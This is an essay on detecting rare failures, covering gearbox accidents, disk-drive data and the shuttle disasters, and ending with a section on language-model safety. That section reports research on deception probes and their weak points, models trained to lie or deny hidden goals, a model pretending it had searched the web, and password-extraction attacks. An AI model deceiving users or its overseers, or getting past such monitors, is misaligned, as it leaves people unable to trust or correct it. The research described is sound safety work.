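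The researchers tested the score against 12 alternatives on 40 data sets. In each data set, they mixed real anomalies with healthy examples mislabelled as anomalies and with examples from unrelated data sets. A good score should rank the real anomalies above the other examples. The chance that the score ranked a real anomaly above one of the others was 80% on images and 82% on tables of numbers, compared with 74% and 72% for the best alternatives.

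The benefit for detection was smaller. When the team added the top-scoring third of the examples to the training data, average accuracy on images was 83%, compared with 79% for a random third. On tables, which are closer to pump data, the figures were 84% and 83%. The good examples in these tests were real anomalies, so the experiment shows that the score can reject bad examples, but not that a generated failure with a high score is as useful as a real one.

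The score also did worse than chance on photographs of tiles. The real defects looked so different from healthy tiles that they scored as unrealistic. A burst outlet pipe could cause the same problem in pump data. The score measures realism by similarity to existing data, so a realistic example of a failure that nobody has recorded may also score as unrealistic.

Later work casts doubt on how much realism matters. *ASBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of generating defects in product photographs, using four detectors and five data sets. No method was best everywhere, and standard measures of image quality barely predicted how well a detector would perform. On the most widely used data set, two methods that added randomly shaped patches of texture gave an average AUROC of about 98%, compared with 89% to 96% for three that imitated real defects. The researchers attribute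 the difference to the variety of the random shapes, which makes a detector less likely to overfit to a few kinds of defect.

Changing the share of generated defects in training from 25% to 100% usually made little difference, although one of the methods that imitated real defects did noticeably worse at 100%. Combining several methods could improve accuracy. All four detectors did much worse without generated defects, but they were designed to learn from such defects, so this doesn't show that they beat a good one-class detector.

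These findings are compatible with Perini's criteria if realism means staying close to healthy data. A random scratch on a photograph of a real product changes only part of the picture. The equivalent for a pump might be shifting one reading in a healthy window, or breaking the relationship between two. *ASBench* does not test whether variety beats imitation for sensor data as it did for photographs.

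### Failures that designers already imagine

The main objection to invented failures is that they reflect what their designers already have in mind. Villarreal and colleagues chose their seven inputs after watching how the simulated plant responded to pump malfunctions, then tested the detector on the same six types, which made a perfect score much easier to achieve. Random alterations depend less on a list of known faults, but the developer still decides which readings to alter and how. Borrowed failures happened to a real machine, but someone has to judge whether that machine is similar enough to the one being monitored.

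Engineers who use simulated and seeded faults can reply that detectors also need testing on known hazards, and that these faults let them do it quickly and safely. The 3,000 malfunction runs in the NRC study represent 50 hours of simulated operation, whereas the pump operator would need 600 years to record as many failures. A simulated leak also exposed a serious blind spot in a detector, and nobody would open a leak in a working reactor to run that test.

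That leak supports both sides, because the simulation exposed the problem, but only after someone thought to simulate the leak. The result also illustrates why a miss in simulation can be more informative than a detection. A detector that catches a simulated fault may still fail on the real one, but a detector that misses a fault in clean simulated data will probably miss it in a plant too, because real readings are usually noisier. The exception is when the simulator leaves out some effect that the sensors would register.

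The pump's developer can use the five real failures to check the substitutes. A detector trained on simulated or seeded bearing wear should at least catch the three worn bearings in the archive. If it misses one, the developer has good reason to doubt the substitute. If it catches all three, its miss rate for worn bearings could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

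## Service records and accident investigations

Service records and accident reports describe failures that nobody chose, unlike simulated and seeded faults. They also record how people responded to the warnings they had.

### Half a million disk drives

The storage company Backblaze has published daily records of its disk drives since 2013. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) covers 504,624 drives of 99 models. Over 2.0 million drive-years, 31,881 drives failed, or about one per 550,000 hours of running. Each drive failed less often than the nuclear plant pumps in Ma's records, but the fleet was so large that it averaged about 2,400 failures a year.

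Amer and Long repeatedly fitted models to the records up to the end of one year and compared the forecasts with later failures. The table shows how many failures they forecast for every 100 that occurred. The forecasts in the last two rows cover only drives already in service, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Forecasting method | Forecast failures per 100 actual failures |
|---|---|
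| Fixed lifetime curve from earlier simulation studies | 240 |
| Separate wear-out pattern for each drive model | 150 to 173 |
| Common wear-out pattern, with good and bad years | 96 |
| Machine learning on drive health data, one year ahead | 119 |
| Machine learning on drive health data, 90 days ahead | 122 |

The fixed curve combines early defects, a constant background risk and wear-out. It gives the share of drives that fail within t hours as

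1 − exp(−[(t/22,000,000)^0.5 + t/877,000 + (t/120,000)^3]),

which is about 3% in the first year and 13% within five years. Storage researchers, including Amer and Long in earlier work, have used this curve in simulations, but the two could not find where its constants came from. The general shape was right, since the fleet's failure risk did fall in early life and rise again later. The constants were wrong for these drives.

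Giving each drive model its own wear-out pattern improved the statistical score but made the forecast totals far too high. Few drive models had many old drives, and only 2% of the recorded operating time came from drives more than eight years old, so the steep part of each curve was probably extrapolated from younger drives. Forecasting models that gave similar results for the next three years differed by up to 18 percentage points on the share of drives that would last fifteen years, and different assumptions about future trends in failure rates changed that share by up to 27 points.

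The forecasts were also overconfident when they treated failures as independent. Amer and Long checked 169 combinations of drive model and year that had plenty of data. Ranges meant to contain 95% of the annual failure counts contained only 44%. When the forecasts allowed for good and bad years that affect many drives together, the ranges contained 92%.

Even with this many failures to learn from, the best model of individual drives had an AUROC of only 83% for predicting failures in the next 90 days and 74% for the next year. Many detectors in laboratory experiments scored above 95%, but they had the easier task of recognising faults already in progress.

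These results come from one company's fleet. Backblaze counts a drive as failed if staff removed it because they judged it likely to fail, so the failure rate depends partly on replacement policy. Amer and Long cite a study of Google's drives in which the annual failure rate rose from 1.7% in the first year to more than 8.6% in the third. Amer and Long also used the test years while developing their models, so the forecasts may look somewhat better than they would on new data.

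### G-REDL and a single metal chip

Helicopter gearboxes have far fewer failures to learn from. On 1 April 2009, a Super Puma helicopter (G-REDL) carrying oil workers to Aberdeen lost its main rotor, killing all 16 people on board. In its *Air Accident Report* (2011), the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) traced the crash to a fatigue crack in one of the eight second-stage planet gears, which circle a central gear inside the main rotor gearbox.

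The manufacturer had used design calculations and a limit on the gear's service life to argue that such a failure would happen less than once per billion flying hours. Operating experience could not have confirmed this, because the two helicopter types that used these gears had flown only about 702,000 hours by the end of 2010. Even with no such failures in that time, the rule of three would have supported only a claim of at most one failure per 234,000 hours.

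G-REDL had a system that analysed vibration and magnetic detectors to catch metal chips in the gearbox oil. A week before the crash, the detector near the planet gears raised many warnings.

| Date in 2009 | Warnings from the chip detector | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 667 | The data card did not close down properly, so the ground computer displayed no alert |
| 25 March | 76, then 94 | An engineer found one chip, 2.9 mm long, and colleagues took it for harmless plating |
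| 26–31 March | None | Engineers kept inspecting the detectors and found no more chips |
| 1 April | Four in the minutes before the gearbox broke up | This detector had no cockpit display, so the crew did not know |

The 837 warnings on 24 and 25 March probably all came from the same chip, which was barely long enough to bridge the detector's contacts and kept breaking the circuit. They therefore amounted to a single piece of evidence, like the windows from one failing pump.

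That chip had come from the gear that later failed. The maintenance manual required engineers to open the planet-gear module after finding such a chip and collect any particles from a ring of magnets inside, but they didn't. They had phoned the manufacturer, whose specialist thought the particles came from a different part of the gearbox. The operator had planned to replace the whole gearbox but cancelled the replacement once the engineers classified the chip as plating.

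The vibration system gave no relevant alert. One sensor covered both sets of planet gears. Eighteen of the 98 indicators calculated for that part of the gearbox had alert thresholds, and none of those was for a bearing. Some bearing indicators were also invalid because the software used the wrong gear ratios.

Better thresholds might not have helped. Bearings produce weak, high-frequency vibration that fades with distance, and a planet gear's bearing moves around as the gearbox turns. After the crash, the manufacturer's specialists calculated additional indicators from the raw data. Two were rising, but the specialists said these rises would not have led them to recommend any maintenance. A review of later cases of damaged planet-gear bearing surfaces on this helicopter type found no change in vibration in any of them.

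The chip detector also had a design weakness, because its designers assumed that a failing planet gear would first spall, meaning that its bearing surface would flake and shed many particles. A crack that starts below the surface sheds no particles until it breaks through, and may then shed only a few. The ring of magnets meant to keep debris out of the lower gearbox also stopped some particles from reaching the detectors. The AAIB concluded that the existing methods were unlikely to detect rapid deterioration in this part of the gearbox.

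The manufacturer had missed a chance to learn about such cracks earlier. It believed that damage to the bearing surface could not endanger the helicopter, so it did not routinely send rejected planet gears to its laboratory. As a result, it collected few of the abnormal examples that could have disproved this belief. Investigators heard that overhaul shops had thrown some rejected gears away. The laboratory did examine one gear removed in 2005, but failed to identify the cracks in it.

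### LN-OJF and no chip at all

Soon after the G-REDL crash, EASA ordered more frequent inspections of the chip detectors and the removal of the ring of magnets. Seven years later, on 29 April 2016, the main rotor of another Super Puma, LN-OJF, broke away near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people on board. A second-stage planet gear had again fractured from fatigue. The crack began at a tiny pit in the surface and grew beneath it undetected, according to the Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018).

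This time the chip detectors gave no warning. The AIBN (2018) described the detectors' potential to detect the failure as limited and noted that the certification rules for large helicopters set no performance requirement for them. In its safety recommendations, it asked EASA to introduce one. Two months after the crash, investigators had already judged in the AIBN's *The Helicopter Accident at Turøy* (2016) that neither the mandatory nor the supplementary warning systems were likely to detect a fracture that grew in this way.

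The manufacturer considered the first accident, the loss of G-REDL, mainly a maintenance error and added measures to improve chip detection, according to a passage of the Norwegian report quoted by the trade magazine Vertical. This was understandable, because engineers had held a piece of the failing gear and misidentified it. But the British investigators had also listed as a contributory factor that the detection methods gave no further sign of trouble in the last 36 flying hours. Before the 2016 accident, engineers had no chip to identify.

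A one-class detector trained on more healthy flights would have had the same difficulty as the autoencoder that failed to detect the simulated heat exchanger leak.

### An anomaly detector trained on imperfect data

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) paid for a trial of one-class training on real helicopters. In 2002, mechanics had found a large crack in a Super Puma gearbox only because a secondary crack happened to release a chip. Several vibration indicators had been changing, but none enough to trigger an alert. GE Aviation developed a detector that considered the indicators together and tested it on helicopters flown by Bristow. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes the results.

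GE could not assume that its training data were healthy. Sensors had failed without anyone noticing, and repair shops seldom reported what they found inside gearboxes. It therefore trained the detector in a way meant to remove unknown faults:

1. Model the density of the readings as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, using more clusters than the data seem to need.
2. Measure how well each cluster describes gearboxes in general, as opposed to one particular gearbox.
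3. Remove the least general clusters until a chosen share of the data no longer influences the model. GE would normally remove 1% or 2%, but removed 8% here because so many sensors were faulty.
4. Raise an alert when new readings have a low density under the remaining clusters.

This works if faults are limited to a few gearboxes. If a fault is common across the fleet, its cluster looks general and stays in the model, so the detector treats the fault as normal. Something like this may have happened in the first trial, when the detector missed damaged tail rotor bearings that the existing system had caught. A change of grease had caused similar damage on other aircraft, and GE suspected that the training data included this damage. It was also possible that the model combined too many indicators to detect a change in one. GE later added a simpler model for the shaft, which flagged the damage.

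In a test on old data, the detector flagged the 2002 crack about 40 flying hours before mechanics removed the gearbox. The result is useful, but the developers knew which fault they had to find, because this crack was one of the reasons for the research and GE treated it as the key test.

The live trials measured how often the detector raised alerts.

| Trial | Flying hours | Alerts, existing system | Alerts, new detector | Flying hours per new alert |
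|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 9,951 | 1,381 | 1,484 | 6.7 |
| 2008 | 11,096 | 1,749 | 1,509 | 7.4 |
| 2008, recalculated with a higher threshold | 11,096 | 1,749 | 587 | 19 |

The trials could not establish how many of these alerts were correct. Bristow asked for reports on the condition of rejected gearboxes and other parts, but received none in either trial. GE instead counted a fault as confirmed if the operator decided that maintenance was necessary and the readings then returned to normal. This is weak evidence that a replaced gearbox was faulty. GE found that each gearbox has its own normal range, so fitting a different one can change the readings even if the old one was sound.

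The CAA concluded that the detector was a significant advance, with better fault detection and fewer false alerts. There is good evidence that it found faulty sensors. In the first trial, it found six example faults that the existing system missed, and five of them were instrumentation faults. There is much less evidence about dangerous mechanical faults. In a follow-up study of tail rotors, the CAA had data from only three failures.

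The British investigators asked GE to run the same method on vibration data from the helicopter G-REDL, a case the developers had not chosen, and it detected no anomaly related to the failing gear. The readings for the second-stage planet gears were well within the normal range for the fleet. This was not a completely fair test because some of the bearing indicators were invalid, but the method can only detect faults that affect its input indicators.

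### What false alerts cost

The engineer who found the chip in G-REDL's gearbox did not think it unusual, though it was a sign of a real fault. Mechanics had replaced the helicopter's rotor head three weeks earlier, and that job had caused false alarms on other helicopters by leaving harmless particles in the gearbox.

False alarms also helped end the use of spectrometric oil analysis on these helicopters. Until the mid-1980s, operators regularly sent oil samples for this analysis, which can find metal particles too small for a chip detector. In 1986 the manufacturer, then called Aerospatiale, told operators that it no longer supported the method. It accepted that the analysis detected some failures early, but objected to the cost of extra maintenance and transport, the lost flying time and the number of unjustified gearbox removals. It maintained that chip detectors, filters and other conventional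 checks fully ensured safety.

After G-REDL, the AAIB recommended that the manufacturer introduce an additional way of finding damage, such as oil analysis. A similar gearbox failure in Brunei in 1980 supported this idea, because later analysis of old oil samples showed that a timely warning had been possible. But the Brunei gearbox had shed large amounts of metal for weeks, so oil analysis might have given less warning of G-REDL's crack, and none while the crack was still below the surface.

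In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* described maintenance firms as adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. In the CAA trials, Bristow replaced one accessory gearbox after a brief spike in the readings, although they had returned to normal before the removal. On another helicopter, a short circuit in a sensor cable led mechanics to do unnecessary work on the tail rotor.

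To reduce Bristow's workload in the second trial, GE's analysts screened the alerts and sent a daily report of those worth following up. When the readings were ambiguous, Bristow could keep a gearbox in service and monitor it closely instead of removing it. The higher threshold would have cut alerts by over 60% and still flagged 14 of the 15 example cases. But GE selected those examples after the fact, so they can't show how many less obvious faults the higher threshold would miss.

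### Challenger and the undamaged flights

People can make similar mistakes without a detector. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers and managers discussed whether cold weather would affect the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Seven earlier flights had O-ring damage, at joint temperatures from 53 °F to 75 °F (12 °C to 24 °C). Damage occurred at both ends of that range, so comparing those seven flights showed no clear effect of temperature.

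Engineers at the company that made the boosters nevertheless argued against launching in the cold. Managers overruled them. A joint failed, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights to the comparison.

| Joint temperature | Flights with O-ring damage | Other flights |
|---|---|---|
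| 63 °F (17 °C) or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66 °F (19 °C) or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21,

or about 1 in 300. The comparison of damaged flights could not reveal this because every flight in it had damage, whatever the temperature. A pump operator would make the same mistake by studying only the five failures. If three of them happened at full flow, that means nothing until the operator knows how much of the time healthy pumps run at full flow.

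Even with the complete record, any precise probability of damage on launch day would have been an extrapolation, because engineers expected the joints to be at about 30 °F (−1 °C), more than 20 °F colder than on any previous flight. The pattern in the record was still a good reason to wait for warmer weather.

### Columbia, past survival and an untested prediction

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

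Foam had come off the space shuttle's external tank on more than 80% of the flights for which photographs existed. Six flights before Columbia's last are known to have lost foam from the same part of the tank, and all landed safely. Managers came to see foam strikes as damage to repair between flights rather than as a danger to the crew.

Six safe landings are weak evidence of safety. If each flight had carried the same independent risk, they would show with 95% confidence only that the risk was below 39%. The foam also varied in size and path from flight to flight, so a safe landing might have meant that the shuttle could withstand a strike or that the foam had missed every vital part. As with the quiet pump hours, the record was reassuring only if a danger would probably have become apparent by then.

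While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage from a foam strike with a model called Crater, which predicted how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. Tests had validated Crater for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated the foam's volume at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that limit.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in earlier tests, but those tests had also used small pieces. The engineers were therefore extrapolating both the model and their knowledge of its errors beyond the sizes tested. The foam had hit one of the wing's front-edge carbon panels, which behave differently from tiles. When investigators later fired a similar piece of foam at such a panel, it made a hole about 16 inches (40 cm) across.

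These errors need different remedies. NASA already had the data to correct the Challenger comparison, and adding the undamaged flights would have taken minutes. To settle the question about foam, NASA needed to know how close each strike had come to causing a disaster, and a longer list of safe landings would have helped much less. NASA also needed to test Crater with large pieces of foam, because reanalysis could not show how it performed at a size nobody had tried.

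### Why accidents cannot give a miss rate

These cases are an extremely selective sample, because investigators studied them only after something had failed. Their reports can show that a detector can miss a particular fault, and often why. The reports can't be used to estimate how frequently it does, because successful warnings lead to repairs rather than accident inquiries.

The AAIB describes one such success. In March 2011, engineers found small metal particles in the gearbox of G-REDN, another Super Puma from the same operator. They monitored it closely for 25 flying hours and found no more. A routine inspection 87 flying hours after the first find turned up three more particles. The operator removed the gearbox, which had a damaged second-stage planet gear. The chip detector had worked, but the 25 hours without new particles were no more reliable a sign of a healthy gearbox than the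 week without them before G-REDL crashed.

Dividing accidents by flying hours gives a very uncertain accident rate. One fatal planet-gear failure in 702,000 hours is about 1.4 per million hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 7.9. Choosing this gear because it had just failed also tends to make the rate too high.

The chip detector's miss rate should instead be calculated from the number of planet gears that developed dangerous damage, whether or not anyone caught it in time. The manufacturer knew of nine cases of spalling on this helicopter type between 2001 and 2009, but that list was incomplete, and nobody can now examine the gears that the overhaul shops threw away.

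## Detectors for rare misbehaviour in language models

Companies that run language models have the pump operator's problem on a larger scale. Their models answer billions of queries, but few of the replies involve serious misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, used automated graders to check about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The graders marked 63 in 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies as harassment and fewer than 5 in 100,000 as extremist content.

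A grader can recognise those categories from the text. Deliberate deception is harder to confirm, because a false statement may be a lie, a mistake or part of a story the user asked for. Engineers can open a gearbox to check a suspect gear for cracks, but there is no equally reliable way to check whether a model's false statement was meant to deceive. Developers who want to detect deception therefore construct their own examples, much as engineers seed faults in pumps.

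### Training on constructed lies

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a deception score.

Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors published a probe of this kind in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) and Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe the method:

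1. Take a statement of fact and insert it as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest.
2. Record the activations for the start of the statement, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't simply check whether the statement is true.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction the model had received.
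4. To judge a new reply, average the scores of its tokens.
5. Set the alarm threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies exceed it.

The training set can be small. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used 306 pairs for a similar probe.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one of the tests, a role-play in which the model is a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If the bot trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information.

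Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors reported that their probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work and found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores a reply by the average across its tokens. Correcting the threshold, without changing the probe, reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

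Another probe was even more sensitive to its threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 97.9%. It detected 56.8% of cases at a 2% false alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. If 1 case in 10,000 were deceptive, as in the pump example, about 1 alarm in 350 would be real at the 2% rate and 1 in 530 at the 1% rate. The 1% rate is worse on this measure because it halves the false alarms but loses two-thirds of the real ones. The calculation treats each task as a single turn, and longer tasks would produce more false alarms.

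### What a probe may learn instead

The two versions in each training pair differ only in the instruction, so a probe may learn to recognise an instruction to be dishonest instead of deception itself. Deliberately introduced pump faults can mislead a detector in a similar way. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that some probes detected deceptive prompts whether or not the model then deceived anyone. Probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs also failed after trivial changes to the text. Adding examples in four writing styles helped them work on styles outside the training data.

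*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related ambiguity. If the true answer and the answer the task calls for are the same in every training example, researchers can't tell from the data which of the two a probe has learned to track. When such a probe fails on a deceptive model, they may wrongly conclude that the model has hidden or lost the true answer.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three models. The models gave some answers as ordinary assistants and others in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many probes failed to flag the false answers, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same role-play instructions.

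To find out why, the researchers built tests in which the false answer had a property that usually goes with truth. In one, the model was told to calculate 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". A probe that tracked obedience to instructions would rate "[11]" as more honest.

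Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests of this kind. The researchers' own probe, whose training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. This is good evidence that better training data can remove a known shortcut, but the tests cover only shortcuts the researchers thought of.

### Are the labels right?

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind raise the more basic objection that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They give several cases that look like deception but may have another explanation.

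| What the model does | Another explanation |
|---|---|
| Gives wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice | Training has produced a reflex, with no aim of misleading Alice |
| Plays a secret service agent and assures the president that a facility is secure | The model is writing fiction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro even added stage directions |
| Says it is Qwen, after a prompt tells Gemini that it is Qwen | The prompt has changed what the model believes about itself |

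Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might also detect strategic ones, but they object that nobody can check this without confirmed cases of strategic lying. Similarly, the pump's developer can't measure how often a detector misses cracked shafts without examples of them. A company would want such a check before pausing a product because of a probe's alarm.

If a reply is labelled deceptive only when the model's written reasoning reveals the deception, a deceptive reply without such reasoning would be labelled honest. A detector could also score well by recognising only the written intention to deceive.

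### Two replies

Cooney and colleagues responded by training 13 models to hide something and checking that each acted on what it denied knowing. One model used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but denied knowing that the user was female. The researchers kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

The next table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing scores 0.50.

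| Detector | Lies in response to a prompt | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is circular, because proving that a model is lying requires a method that already detects the lie. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that this method finds.

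Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a much larger training set of 163,016 conversations. To avoid judging intent, they trained their probes to detect statements that contradict something established earlier in the conversation. For most examples, they took an existing conversation and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a reply that was either true or false. They estimate that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

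More training data improved the probes' performance, which was still rising on tests with AI agents when the training set reached about 153,000 conversations. The researchers also tested the probes on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was above 90% for five models, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last.

These results are better than those of Cooney and colleagues, but the improvement may not be due entirely to the probes. A simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to admit or deny lying when asked, had a median AUROC of 91.3%, slightly above the probe's 90.8%. The test again used only lies that a monitor had found in the models' written reasoning.

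Hollinsworth and colleagues say their data are largely artificial and that false alarms may be a problem in real use. Half of the training conversations contain a falsehood, a far higher share than in real use. The data cover many more ways of lying than the 306 pairs did, but nobody knows how closely these lies resemble those of a model with a goal of its own.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can estimate how often a new model will misbehave from real conversations rather than constructed examples. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write another. They graded the new replies and used the rate of each type of misbehaviour as a forecast.

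For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. It was less successful at predicting GPT-5.4's actual rates, where it was more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour and its average score was no better.

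The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test software and the live product. An accurate forecast therefore required realistic tools as well as a representative sample of conversations.

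Replaying conversations can also miss very rare failures. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers could expect to notice a new type of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of them. That is about seven times the limit from the rule of three, partly because they assumed they would need ten examples to recognise a new type in their audit. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have a 90% chance of not appearing in a million conversations.

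### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks by measuring how close each test query comes to producing a bad output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate the probability p of a particular harmful sentence without waiting for the model to write it. The method has four steps:

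1. Calculate p for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the one query in n with the highest risk: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability as p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods. The upper tails of many distributions become nearly straight when plotted on a suitable scale.

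Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and sees no bad output. The riskiest query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one, and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in a million chance. A line through those two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. The last three rows of the table are forecasts.

| Riskiest query in | Score ψ | Chance of a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
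| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

If the line holds, the chance of at least one bad output is about 12% in 100,000 queries and 74% in a million. We learn much less from seeing no failures in 1,000 replies, because by the rule of three that result is compatible with up to 300 failures in 100,000. The forecast is more precise because it uses near misses. NASA lacked this kind of information about foam strikes.

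Jones and colleagues compared their method with a log-normal alternative, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so typical queries largely determine its forecast. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

| What they forecast | Straight-line tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions: risk of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
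| Harmful instructions: share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Harmful instructions: chance of any bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: risk of the worst prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above a risk threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The first row still corresponds to a typical error of about 50-fold, compared with 250-fold for the log-normal method. The straight-line method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

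These tests were favourable in one respect, because the test and deployment queries came from the same automatically generated pool and so differed in number but not in kind.

### A kind of failure missing from the test set

The forecast can fail badly if deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 uses a trick that gives it a 50% chance of producing a bad output. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, so the fitted line would probably not change. But 100,000 queries would include two on average, raising the expected number of bad outputs from 0.13 to about 1.1. The rule of three's limit of 300 would still be correct, since it assumes nothing about the shape of the tail.

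Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, also found such underestimates with real prompts. They used chatbot users' prompts that were labelled toxic in a public data set, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

A better formula can't accurately forecast failures on rare queries if the common queries carry little information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its worst failures lie close to the forecast line. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the small set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

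A model could become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast improved greatly, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks adjustments meant to raise a risk score.

In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold, or the error itself roughly eightfold. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction to the forecast each reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

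The second experiment used a simulated agent that had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, which were common in only about 0.15% of the layouts. The squared error fell 14-fold, close to the 15-fold reduction from training the agent to perform better. Adding a statistical correction increased these reductions to 52-fold and 26-fold respectively. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error 3.2-fold.

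The method addresses rare failures missing from a particular test set, but the developer must have examples of them for training. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords, layouts and prompts, but only of the kinds used in training. A type of attack left out of training could still produce failures far above the line.

### Estimating the rarest outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate how often a random input will make a model choose one particular token. This is a narrower problem than forecasting the riskiest query in a larger deployment. They specify the input distribution exactly, and the probabilities can be as low as one in a billion.

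They compared two approaches. The first uses importance sampling to search for inputs that trigger the token. The second extrapolates from activations on ordinary inputs. One version of this splits each set of activations into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. A thousand inputs yield a million combinations, some of which may trigger the token even if none of the real inputs did.

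*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out weaknesses in both the trigger search and the recombination of activations. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no trigger and gives an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoids this, but it treats the two recombined parts as independent and tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

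Their own method estimates the probability in a series of easier steps. If a tenth of the activations pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on for five thresholds, the estimated probability is 1 in 100,000. This method was often more accurate than recombination in small models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, recombination could do better because its errors tend to be overestimates.

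Importance sampling involves deliberately seeking out failures, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Extrapolating from near misses avoids this danger but depends on an assumption about the tail of the distribution.

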